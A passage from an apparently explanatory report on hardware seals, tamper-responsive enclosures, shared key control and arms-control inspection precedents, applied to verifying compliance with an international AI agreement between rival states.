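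In a small blind test at a conference on seals, 72 tamper-detection experts examined packages of food and medicine, some of which an undergraduate had quickly tampered with. The experts did no better than random guessing. The result is discouraging, although consumer packaging is less secure than a nuclear seal.

### How much better inspection helps

Johnston reports that about 60 per cent of the team's attacks had a simple, cheap countermeasure, and another 30 per cent had a more complicated one. Some countermeasures changed the seal slightly, but more often they changed how people installed and checked it. One example is giving inspectors a genuine seal to hold beside the one they are checking, which most did not have. Training them to look for signs of the most likely attacks also helps. These percentages don't measure how often inspectors would catch an intruder after adopting the countermeasures.

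A laboratory examination should catch more attacks than the usual check. Johnston and Garcia graded 289 defeats of 198 seal designs by the most thorough inspection each could evade, from the usual check to a full forensic analysis. For about 15 per cent of the defeats, they knew of no method that could reveal the attack. A more thorough inspection might therefore detect the other 85 per cent, which is a strong reason to send a random sample of seals to the laboratory.

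Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, found that users almost never adopted the simple changes that could dramatically improve a seal. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who were alarmed by a weakness, relaxed on hearing that it was easy to fix, and then didn't fix it. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid this by including in its text the inspection steps and a deadline for responding to any newly discovered weakness.

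### Replies and later designs

US laboratories replied that they had modified seals for the IAEA's use, according to *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003). The IAEA's handbook says that an independent body looks for weaknesses in every seal the agency authorises. The agency's newest seals came into use after the Los Alamos studies, so those studies don't show how well the new seals would resist an attack.

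Johnston and colleagues doubt that modifying a domestic seal is enough for treaty verification. In a national weapons store, the guards own the building and face a small number of criminals or disloyal employees. Under a treaty, the suspected cheat owns the building, can use a state's laboratories, and is alone with the seal much of the time. The developer and its government are in the same position as that suspected cheat. *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions*, a letter in Physics Today, calls counterfeiting and tamper detection "largely unsolved problems".

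Nuclear verification has worked fairly well with imperfect seals. Baker looked at the strongest systems in wide use for three kinds of nuclear treaty and found no known major failures, despite a few known attempts at serious violations. This record isn't due to seals alone, because inspectors also had cameras, measurements and intelligence reports. It would also leave out any seal that was defeated without detection. Still, the record suggests that a weak seal can be useful as part of a larger system.

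Johnston proposed changing what a seal stores. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an intrusion until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide or erase it. An *anti-evidence* seal stores a secret whose presence shows that nobody has opened the seal, and destroys the secret at the first disturbance. The intruder then has no evidence to erase and would have to guess the secret to restore it. A guess has a one in 65,536 chance of being right if the secret is two bytes long, and about one in 4.3 billion if it is four.

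The team's prototype, the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts. It works as follows:

1. When the owner sets it, the device picks a random key, which the owner also keeps.
2. When the container opens, the device combines the key with the time to calculate a short code. It displays both the time and the code.
3. It then erases the key, so nobody can use it to calculate the code for a later time.
4. An inspector who opens the container at 2 pm should see 2 pm and the correct code. An earlier time or a wrong code means that someone got there first.

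The inspector doesn't need to know the right code in advance. Having to report it to headquarters proves that the inspector looked, which deals with the problem of made-up checks in step 5 of the procedure. Johnston and colleagues apply the same idea to live monitoring, using a regular "all OK" signal that stops after an intrusion. This is much like the chain of hashes proposed earlier for the metal room.

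The seal works only if its secret stays hidden. A state could take the seal to a laboratory and try to read its memory before the seal detected the attempt. To protect against the developer's government, the device would therefore need a much stronger casing than an $8 prototype has.

### Adding up several seals

If one seal is unreliable, the obvious response is to use more. Suppose an intruder has to get past *n* seals, and each has a chance *q* of revealing the intrusion. If the seals are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it is

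*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each of five seals independently has a 30 per cent chance of revealing an intrusion, all five will fail to reveal it 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), and at least one will reveal it the other 83 per cent. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call this a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer covers the holes in the others.

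However, extra seals help less if they share a weakness, and five seals of the same model probably do. If a technique that fools the inspector on one seal always works on the other four, the chance of detection stays at 30 per cent. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer has found a perfect technique for that model. If it has, the seals reveal nothing, and if it hasn't, each has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the intrusion. Each seal still works 30 per cent of the time on average, but the chance that at least one of the five reveals the intrusion is only 49 per cent.

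| Five seals, each with a 30% chance | Chance of detection | Being caught must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 1.2 times the gain |
| Even chance of a shared, perfect technique | 49% | 2 times the gain |
| One technique works on all or none | 30% | 3.3 times the gain |

The last column applies the earlier deterrence condition, *p × C > G*. Even the arrangement in the bottom row would deter a developer's government that stood to lose five times what it could gain. Using seals with different patterns, from different makers, would deter a government with less to lose relative to its gain.

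The formula also applies only to seals layered one behind another, so that the intruder has to pass all of them. If five seals are on five separate doors, the intruder has to defeat only one and will pick the weakest.

More seals also mean more false alarms. If an inspector wrongly reports damage on 2 per cent of untouched seals, a visit to five seals has about a 10 per cent chance of a false accusation. Over a year of monthly visits, the chance is 70 per cent. Johnston and Garcia note that inspectors usually face a trade-off between missing real attacks and reporting imaginary ones, and that for most uses the two errors are about equally bad. Between rival states, a false accusation could end the agreement, so inspectors should treat a suspicious seal as a reason to look more closely, under the alarm rules in a later section.

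### Sealing the two servers

A server is an awkward thing to seal. Its makers want technicians to replace fans, power supplies and drives in seconds, often without opening the lid, and air or water has to flow through it constantly. The rival could deal with the openings in its cabinet like this:

| Opening | How to close and seal it | What could still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Rack doors, side panels and roof | One electronic fibre loop through all of them, plus a passive loop seal on each door | A hole cut in a panel, which a laser scan should reveal |
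| Server chassis | A metal frame over the lid and every removable part, with passive seals of a different make | Anything altered before the frame went on |
| Cable ports | Permanent plugs in unused ports; sealed covers over connectors in use | A device attached further along the cable |
| Cooling connections | A fixed metal grille for air, or sealed couplings for water pipes | A thin probe through the grille |

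To alter the rival's server, an intruder would have to defeat three different seals: the electronic loop, the passive seal on a door and the seal on the frame. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of revealing the attempt, the chance that at least one does is 66 per cent. The instructor in the same cabinet signs the answers, so it needs its own frame and seals.

The developer should add its own seal beside each of the rival's. Otherwise, after the developer has certified the equipment, the rival's technicians might open the cabinet during a visit and add a memory chip. With two sets of seals, neither party can open the cabinet alone without risking discovery. The developer would seal its own cabinet in the same way, because the rival's inspectors will walk past it on every visit.

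Every repair to sealed equipment breaks some seals and gives somebody a chance to cheat, so the parties should seal as little as possible. Pumps, air filters, spare power supplies and the optical splitters can stay outside the cabinet. The servers should have no drives, which removes one common reason to open them. The EOSS's main batteries, which last two years, sit in an outer housing, so an inspector can change them without opening the part that holds the keys.

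The electronic loop also limits how many results a break-in puts in doubt. If inspectors find only a broken passive seal, they can't tell when it broke, so they have to doubt every "compliant" answer since their last visit. A trustworthy log might show that the door opened for nine minutes on a particular night. The rival could then ask that "compliant" results from before that night stand and that later records be checked again on a replacement machine.

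## Enclosures that sense or respond to intrusion

Seals on the rival's cabinet can't stop an intruder from copying the key that signs its answers. The developer's government could then use that key to forge "compliant" answers until the inspectors' next visit. The rival therefore needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which erases the key before an intruder can read it. Banks have long used such enclosures to protect the keys that secure PINs and payments.

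### How a bank module protects its keys

The best-known examples are IBM's cryptographic cards, beginning with the IBM 4758 in the 1990s. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, describe the protection of a later model, the 4765:

1. A flexible plastic sheet wraps the whole circuit board. Conductive tracks zigzag across it in four layers, at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. Hard, opaque resin covers the sheet.
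2. A circuit inside constantly measures the tracks' electrical resistance. Additional sensors can detect light or an abnormal temperature or voltage.
3. The keys sit in memory that loses its contents without power. A battery keeps this memory and the sensors running when the computer is off.
4. If a drill cuts a track, the resistance changes and the circuit erases the keys.

The battery causes many of the practical problems. If it runs flat, the card loses its keys. The sensors have to run on it from the day the card leaves the factory, so heat, cold or vibration in transit can set off a false alarm. Suppliers typically ship such cards by priority delivery, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified the 4765 for use only between 10 and 35 °C.

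The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of physical security. At Level 4, the highest, the envelope must detect penetration from any direction, and the module must then immediately erase any unprotected keys. The module must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and against attempts to cause errors in its circuits.

A device can get a high security rating without a fine mesh. HP's Atalla module had tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart, yet versions of it passed at both Level 3 and Level 4 of the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. According to Immler and colleagues, the only apparent difference was that the Level 4 version also erased its keys outside a set temperature range. They add that evaluators expect every device to be vulnerable to some attack, and that certification depends on how much effort the attack would take.

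In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson of Cambridge University defeated the protection of two certified payment terminals, exposing card details and PINs. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues cite that study in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) but know of no public attack on a state-of-the-art bank module. This is encouraging, but a government that had found an attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

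### Covers that supply their own key

A physical unclonable function (PUF) turns random manufacturing variations into a secret number. If the variations are in the enclosure itself, damage to the enclosure destroys the secret, so the enclosure doesn't need constant battery-powered monitoring. *B-TREPID* (2018) applied this idea to an envelope. Immler and colleagues then made a 14 cm square cover from ordinary flexible circuit board.

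The cover contains a grid of electrodes. The capacitance between them (their ability to store charge) differs slightly between covers, and a circuit underneath turns 128 measurements into a key. At the factory, the circuit encrypts the device's secrets with this key, stores some correction data, and discards the key. Each time the device starts, the circuit checks for broken tracks, measures the cover again, and rebuilds the key. The correction data compensates for small changes, but a hole should change the measurements so much that the circuit gets the wrong key.

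Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and drilled into several of them:

| Attack | Measurements ruined, out of 128 | Secret information destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | About 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, cut tracks rejoined with copper wire | 18 | About 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, cut tracks repaired | 8 | About 28 bits |

An attacker has to guess the bits that the hole destroyed. An ordinary computer can quickly try every 28-bit value, and a state could probably try every 62-bit value. A second type of measurement would still have revealed all these attacks. Immler and colleagues suspect that an attacker could make this measurement less effective by patching the hole with a piece of another cover, but they lacked the tools to try. However, their 5 mm attack was easier than a real one, because they rejoined the inner tracks before fitting the cover.

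The covers tolerate temperature changes much better than IBM's card. Between −20 and 60 °C, typical measurements on the three covers tested drifted by about a quarter of the amount that counts as damage. But *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes an unavoidable dilemma, because correcting the measurements for environmental changes can also hide some of an attacker's damage.

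*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) calculates what it takes to meet both demands. The device should fail to rebuild its key at most once in a million starts, or even once in a billion, while an attacker should face 128 bits of guesswork. One practical scenario requires at least 459 measurements of three bits each. The two designs aren't directly comparable, but a cover with 128 measurements would probably fall well short.

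In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) favour PUF covers partly because a sensor running on a small battery can't measure very sensitively. They acknowledge that battery-powered sensors have the advantage of responding instantly. A PUF cover can't react while the power is off. At the next start, it can reveal damage but not when it happened. The date matters for a shared verifier because it determines which "compliant" answers are in doubt.

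### Sensing a whole server with radio waves

A whole server is hard to wrap in a fine mesh, so Staat and colleagues instead placed two antennas inside a server's metal case and sent radio waves between them. The waves bounce off everything inside, so opening the lid or inserting a needle changes the received signal. The system compares each reading with a reference taken when the server was known to be untouched and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

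For ten days, a robot pushed a 1 mm thick needle 4 cm deep through holes in the lid of a working Dell server while the processors' workload varied. With laboratory equipment, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, with no false alarms. With radios costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

These results give limited reassurance. The researchers left out part of the server that the antennas covered poorly, and needles close to a wall were hard to detect. An intruder who knew the design would aim for those places. The researchers also set the threshold after collecting the data, at a level that excluded every false alarm. Even if they had set it beforehand, ten days without a false alarm would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that false alarms happen less than about once every three days, and a system that erases keys needs them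 to be far rarer than that.

Speed is another limit. The equipment took 0.25 to 0.7 seconds per reading and averaged ten readings, so an alarm could take several seconds. That is fast enough to record a break-in but perhaps too slow to protect a key.

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) found in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* that fans are a particular problem. They used a desktop computer, a thinner needle and a much narrower frequency band, which would interfere less with other radio equipment. They also added a panel of 64 small switchable reflectors to change how the waves travelled.

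| Conditions | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off, random reflector settings | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, tuned reflectors, threshold set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, tuned reflectors, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the reflectors nearly cancelled the effect of the fan, but the system still missed about one needle in five. Even a 2.4 per cent error rate would cause a false alarm every few minutes if the system took a reading every few seconds.

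The reflectors also help against a more sophisticated attack, in which an intruder builds a replica of the computer, uses it to work out how a needle would change the signal, and transmits a second signal to cancel the change. If the reflectors' settings are secret, the intruder can't calculate the right cancelling signal, although transmitting an average of the likely ones still hides some needles.

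### What changes with an AI server

Size is the first obstacle. An eight-GPU server has an outer surface of roughly 1.8 square metres, about the area of 90 of Immler's covers. A cabinet 2 metres high, 60 cm wide and 1.2 metres deep has about 8.6 square metres. Covering the cabinet with a single layer of tracks 0.3 mm apart would take about 29 km of track, and a break anywhere would trigger the alarm.

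Heat is harder still to manage, because all of it has to get through the enclosure. A bank module is a plug-in card, and a standard PCI Express slot supplies at most 75 watts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a figure of up to 1,200 watts for one Nvidia B200. Eight of these chips can produce 9.6 kilowatts, and the 72 in one of Nvidia's racks can produce about 86 kilowatts, not counting the other components.

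Water cooling needs a much smaller opening than air cooling. To remove 9.6 kilowatts with air that warms by 15 °C, fans must move about half a cubic metre a second. At 3 metres a second, that requires an opening about 42 cm square. Water that warms by 10 °C only needs to flow at about 0.23 litres a second, which a pipe 1.4 cm across can carry at 1.5 metres a second. A second pipe of the same size returns the water.

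Petrie and Aarne suggest closing the larger opening with metal-coated foam, which would let air through but leave no straight path for a probe. Radio sensors could monitor the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no outside water enters. Liquid cooling would also remove the need for most of the fans that disturb radio sensing, but the effect of pumps and moving liquid on the readings would still need testing.

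Cables create more gaps. Optical fibre is the easiest to protect, because it carries no electricity and fits through a narrow metal tube that blocks most radio waves. Power cables are thicker and need filters. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting valuable models, calls for shielded rack enclosures. Shielding keeps signals in but doesn't detect drilling, so it would complement the sensors.

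Vibration could cause false readings if any part is loose. When Immler and colleagues exposed covers to heat and humidity to simulate ageing, only unsecured flaps gave seriously unstable measurements. Staat and colleagues didn't test vibration or mechanical shocks, so a sensor for an AI server would need a long trial beside working pumps.

The need for repairs may decide which type of enclosure is used. If each GPU has a 5 per cent chance of needing replacement in a year, a sealed server with eight has a 34 per cent chance of needing at least one replacement, and a rack with 72 has a 98 per cent chance. A resin-covered mesh can't be opened and closed again, so each repair would destroy it. A radio system can take a new reference reading after an authorised repair. Petrie and Aarne also suggest including spare chips, which is easier when every chip connects to a central switch than when each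 passes data to its neighbours.

### FlexHEG

Petrie and Aarne studied how to fit such an enclosure to ordinary AI chips. Their proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts the AI chip, its memory and a small *guarantee processor* inside a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor checks how the chip is used and signs a claim, such as that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without having to reveal anything else.

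*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls for the whole design to be open for anyone to inspect. The processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the chip unless it had installed an approved update in the past three months. The chip's owner, or a group of states acting jointly, could set these rules.

The guarantee processor has to monitor the AI chip's activity. In the version that Petrie and Aarne develop furthest, all data and instructions going to and from the chip pass through the processor. A modified network card might do this job, and third parties could fit one without redesigning the chip. The processor also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and its own protection against physical attack.

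They suggest making the guarantee processor trustworthy by publishing its design and scanning randomly chosen chips to check that they match the design. Another option is to use three processors from different makers and take a majority vote. In the running example, the rival's instructor plays a role similar to the guarantee processor's, but only the rival has to trust the instructor.

The size of the enclosure affects how much data the system has to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an Nvidia H100 and its memory would take computation equal to about 11 per cent of the chip's capacity. Encrypting traffic on the fast links between GPUs would take about 3 per cent, and on the slower connection towards the wider network about 0.5 per cent. An enclosure around a whole server avoids most of this work because the memory and the fast links stay inside.

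#### Evident or responsive

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past use, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. It would probably be quicker and simpler to build, since it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They want a promise about future use to be backed by an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if it is breached. Otherwise a state could openly leave the agreement, break the enclosures and use the chips as it liked.

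They list three ways to disable a chip. Capacitors could send a damaging surge through it, which could work with existing designs. Thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches could change permanently and leave the chip useless, but the manufacturer would have to build them in. A more experimental option is a small charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, which could destroy key components. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the response circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

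A PUF cover is a compromise between the two kinds. Petrie and Aarne point out that it may take seconds to generate its key, so it would also need faster sensors. Losing the key might not disable the chip either. If the key protected only the chip's firmware, a rogue employee could leak the firmware once and unlock every device.

#### Doubts about state attackers

Petrie and colleagues say that flexHEG should withstand even determined states, and they are confident that some version is feasible. Petrie and Aarne count four existing products with the highest FIPS rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and know of no public break of any. But they think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find it hard to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced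 attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) grades attackers by ability and objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. The number of devices matters too. A state would have to defeat thousands of enclosures to misuse a data centre with 100,000 flexHEG chips, so even a modest cost for each would add up, but it might need to defeat only one to forge a shared verifier's signature. A rival state relying on that verifier can spend far more on its enclosure and inspect it often, but shouldn't assume that the enclosure will hold.

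### What companies have built

TamperSec, a company associated with the engineer Jonathan Happel, is working on enclosures for AI hardware. According to a hiring notice posted on the forum LessWrong by the user jonathan h, the product prevents modifications as small as a few nanometres to AI chips. The company also hopes to stop people from extracting data or disabling controls built into the chips. The notice, which sought engineers to design and prototype sensor layers, gives no figures for detection, false alarms or cooling, so readers cannot compare the product with Immler's covers or Staat's radios.

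Speakers at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) reported tests of a mechanism that destroys a chip when a sensor detects tampering. They called it practical and ready to deploy, including on AI accelerators. However, even a reliable mechanism fails if the sensor misses the tampering, and the published sensor tests used much smaller or cooler equipment than a modern AI server.

FlexHEG is mostly a design. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which a guarantee processor might monitor. They hoped that full systems could be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that if chip makers had to build the features into their own designs, such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development.

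### When erasure destroys evidence

Automatic erasure deters only attackers who want the secrets. Staat and colleagues note that an attacker would gain nothing by jamming their radio system, because jamming would trigger the response. This is true of a thief, but a developer that wanted to escape a bad result could trigger the erasure on purpose by jamming the radio, overheating the room or cutting the power until the battery died, then call it an accident.

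The rival, which built the enclosure, could also abuse the response by deliberately making the enclosure fail and then accusing the developer of breaking in. An accidental failure would look much the same from outside, especially if the response had destroyed the sensor readings along with the keys.

The records would survive, and the rival could demand them again on a replacement machine, as it could after a deliberate wipe. But losing the server's memory might destroy evidence of what an intruder changed, and burning out the GPUs would make the intrusion even harder to investigate.

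Repeated accidents could also buy a lot of time. If each replacement takes two weeks, one accident a year stops the checks for about 4 per cent of the time, while one a month stops them for 46 per cent. The agreement therefore needs a limit on unexplained erasures and a deadline for catching up on missed checks. (A later section covers how the parties should handle alarms.)

### Which kind suits the two servers

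The rival should put a tamper-responsive enclosure around its instructor and leave its server in a tamper-evident one. The instructor holds the signing key and the unreleased numbers for the alarm signal, which are the rival's most valuable secrets in the room. It is small and produces little heat, so a bank-style mesh should fit. The server holds mainly the developer's own records, runs hot, needs repairs, and would be very expensive to wrap in a mesh.

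Each type of sensor should trigger a response that matches its reliability:

| Sensor | Location | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Broken mesh, or dangerous temperature or voltage | Around the instructor | Erase the signing key and the remaining alarm numbers |
| Fibre loop on doors and panels | Around the cabinet | Stop the check, clear the server's memory and log the time |
| Radio sensing, if the parties use it | Inside the cabinet | Log the reading and ask for an inspection |

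Nothing should destroy the GPUs. The agreement depends on establishing how the servers have been used, and disabling these eight GPUs would not stop the developer from breaking the rules with its thousands of others.

The developer may object to radio sensing, since it spent money on a metal room to guard against hidden transmitters and the rival wants to install a transmitter openly. The room should block the signal, but the developer would still have to check the radios as carefully as the rest of the rival's equipment. The parties should add the radios only after a trial on a liquid-cooled server. Until then, the fibre loop and the passive seals can protect the cabinet.

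A resin-covered instructor causes a similar problem, because the developer can't open it without erasing the keys. Before the rival loads any keys, the developer can dismantle other instructors from the same batch, as it did with the servers. When an instructor leaves service, both parties should open it in the metal room. The rival can take the mesh home to look for signs of attack, and the developer can grind up the memory chips.

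The rival should either make the enclosure or buy it from a country it trusts. Immler and colleagues warn that battery-backed envelopes come from specialised manufacturers, which can leave a buyer dependent on a single supplier. Their cover uses standard circuit board technology, so many countries could produce something similar. The rival could also require both a key from the battery-powered memory and a key from the cover before the instructor can sign. An intruder who disabled the erasure circuit would then still need an intact cover.

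The instructor should copy its sensor readings, in a format fixed in advance, to a separate log that survives an erasure. Both parties can read this log, which must never contain the developer's records. A slow rise in temperature over several hours would suggest a cooling failure, while a sudden break in the mesh would suggest drilling. Neither reading would prove who was responsible, so the rival should keep several tested instructors in the jointly sealed store and resume the checks while the parties argue about the cause.

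## Sharing keys, doors and escorted access

When a GPU in the rival's server fails, someone has to unlock the metal room, break the seals and open the cabinet. Such a repair is either party's best opportunity to cheat, because people, tools and spare parts are beside the machine for a legitimate reason. The parties must therefore agree on who can open each door and who watches while it is open.

### Two locks and four people

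The door of the room can have a steel hasp with two holes, each holding one party's padlock, so that it opens only when both padlocks are off. If a careless installer links the padlocks in a chain, as neighbours often do on a shared farm gate, either party can open the door alone. Each party should supply its own lock and give the other an identical one to take apart. A purely mechanical lock is best, since it has no electronics to inspect.

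Anyone with bolt cutters can open a padlock, so the locks mainly keep people from entering by mistake or later claiming that a technician had permission. The developer needs a way in if the room catches fire while the rival's staff are away. The parties can leave a cutting tool by the door and agree to treat any forced entry as an alarm, whatever the reason.

Many organisations have a two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with something valuable. One person from each party would satisfy the rule, but each party would then depend on a single employee who might be tired, ill or bribed. Requiring at least two people from each party is safer, because it also protects each party from its own staff.

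### Splitting a digital key

After a repair, the instructors (the small trusted computers that check the servers' work) shouldn't start again until both parties approve. If a party kept its approval key on one smart card, a thief would need only that card, and losing it would stop the checks. A better method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, splits a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* reveal nothing.

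Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The device picks a random number, say 3, and calculates

share *x* = 7 + 3*x*, keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

The three holders get 10, 2 and 5. These are points on a line, and any two points determine the line, so two holders can recover the key, 7. A single share is consistent with every possible key. Real keys are far larger numbers, and a higher *k* requires a curve whose equation has more terms.

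Rivals would be making a mistake if they put their key shares in a common pool. If each party held three of six key cards and any four could start the machine, the developer's three holders would need to recruit only one of the rival's. If each of the rival's holders has an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 14 per cent. If the machine instead requires two cards from each party, the developer needs two corrupt holders, and the chance that there are at least two is 0.7 per cent.

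In the arrangement described earlier, each instructor can have its own approval key, split among three people from the party that owns the instructor. No answer leaves the room unless both instructors agree, so both parties have to act to release one, and no device ever holds a key that belongs to both. Each key's shares should be combined only inside its instructor, because any device that rebuilds the key could also copy it.

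### The root key ceremony

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS) provides a well-documented example of shared control. DNS turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and a set of extensions called DNSSEC lets computers check that nobody has altered the answers. These checks depend on one root key. IANA, the organisation that manages the top of the system, keeps copies of the key at two guarded sites in California and Virginia. About every three months, it brings people together at one of the sites to use the key.

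IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes three successive barriers, which together require at least seven people in four roles:

| Barrier | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Safes that hold the cryptographic modules and the means to activate them | Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs |
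| Activation of a module | Three of seven crypto officers |

Nobody may hold two of these roles. Each crypto officer keeps the key to a deposit box that is inside a safe. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), opening the box also requires a guard key, as in a bank.

The officers come from organisations separate from those that run the root zone. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), they must stay as long as the module is active. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of seven shares. The policy also sets the PIN for every card to 11223344, so the protection comes from the safes and the people rather than from a secret PIN.

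IANA chose these combinations so that the chance of a dishonest group being able to pass the barriers would be less than one in a million, assuming that 5 per cent of its trusted people are dishonest. On that assumption, the chance that three or more of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4 per cent. The group would also need dishonest people in the other roles, which makes it much less likely to exist.

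That calculation assumes that people turn dishonest independently. A government could order all of its staff to cheat on the same day, so the developer's side should be counted as one person. Adding more of the developer's people to the quorum would give the rival no extra protection. The requirement for people from separate organisations is the feature worth copying.

IANA's rule for transport is also worth copying. If anyone loses track of a backup device while moving a new key between sites, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. The parties could apply the same rule to spare parts, so that a GPU left unwatched in a van for ten minutes would be sent to a laboratory for dismantling instead of being installed in the server.

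#### A record that outsiders can check

IANA broadcasts its ceremonies live. For the ceremony on 12 November 2026, its *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the computer logs, and the signing computer's software with its hash. Anyone can compare what the participants planned with what they did.

Key ceremonies usually depart a little from their scripts. A crypto officer wrote for LACNIC (2025), Latin America's internet registry, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years with no exceptions to the script. A shared verifier's log should also have room for exceptions, because people who must produce a perfect record may leave things out.

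The log for the metal room can't be fully public, but both parties can sign every entry and keep a copy. Each entry should include a hash of the one before, so nobody can later change or remove an entry without breaking the chain of hashes. A signed log can't reveal a visit that nobody wrote down, so the seals and door sensors have to detect those visits.

#### When the key holders can't come

In February 2020, a safe would not open the day before a ceremony. In *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Kühne, 2020), Kim Davies, who runs IANA's services, explains that a locksmith took about 20 hours over two days to drill into it. The lock's defences against thieves made the work harder. The ceremony took place four days late, and slides by IANA (2020) also list the concern that the key holders might have to fly home before the work was finished.

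Two months later, the pandemic stopped most of them from travelling. Four handed their credentials to IANA staff, who acted for them, and the participants signed nine months of material instead of the usual three.

Rivals couldn't use surrogates this way, because the developer's staff would hold the rival's keys. The rival should instead keep enough card holders in the developer's country, perhaps at its embassy. If nobody can visit, the servers can keep checking records, but the rival should treat the answers as provisional until its inspectors have examined the seals.

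### Watching the gate at Votkinsk and Magna

Arms controllers have more experience with rivals working at each other's sites. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. In July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and a Soviet team of similar size arrived at Magna, Utah. The monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

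At Votkinsk, inspectors could patrol the fence and check what came out, but they could not enter the plant. They had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that the factory still made. The two missiles' first stages looked alike, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and X-ray its contents. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened.

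At Magna, Soviet inspectors checked vehicles carrying a missile stage or any declared cargo larger than 3.68 metres by 1.02 metres. American escorts were always present and confirmed the inspectors' measurements.

The size limit let most traffic pass without a search. A shared verifier can't use one, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, enough for the weights of a large model. Everything that leaves the metal room has to be closely examined or destroyed.

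The X-ray machine, CargoScan, caused the most serious dispute. In March 1990, Soviet officials objected to its operating and safety procedures and refused to let the Americans scan a railcar. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the car sat under American guard for more than a week. Soviet officials then moved it out without a scan, and two more cars followed that day. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both governments spent five days at the plant working out changes. The scanner was running by the end of the month.

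The treaty gave the Americans the right to use the machine, but the two sides had not agreed on every detail of running it. Inspectors used an agreed fallback to look inside the first missile's canister. For the two servers, the parties should likewise agree on a slower fallback for each instrument before anyone disputes its use. If the developer objects to a laser scanner, for example, inspectors could photograph the cabinet's joints and measure them by hand.

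### Short visits under New START

New START used short visits instead of resident inspectors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, each side could make up to 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places such as storage and repair sites. Inspectors had to give at least 32 hours' notice before arriving in the country and named the site only after landing. Slides by DTRA, whose staff escorted the Russian teams, show the visit ending with both sides signing a factual report.

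At a missile base, the host first told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Because the host had to declare the numbers before it knew which missile would be chosen, it couldn't adjust them to fit. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead, ten random choices would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The hashes in the running example serve the same purpose as the host's declaration.

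The pandemic halted these visits in March 2020, and they had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. An agreement that relies on visits should therefore specify how long a gap the parties will tolerate and what happens if a gap lasts longer.

### Equipment with two users

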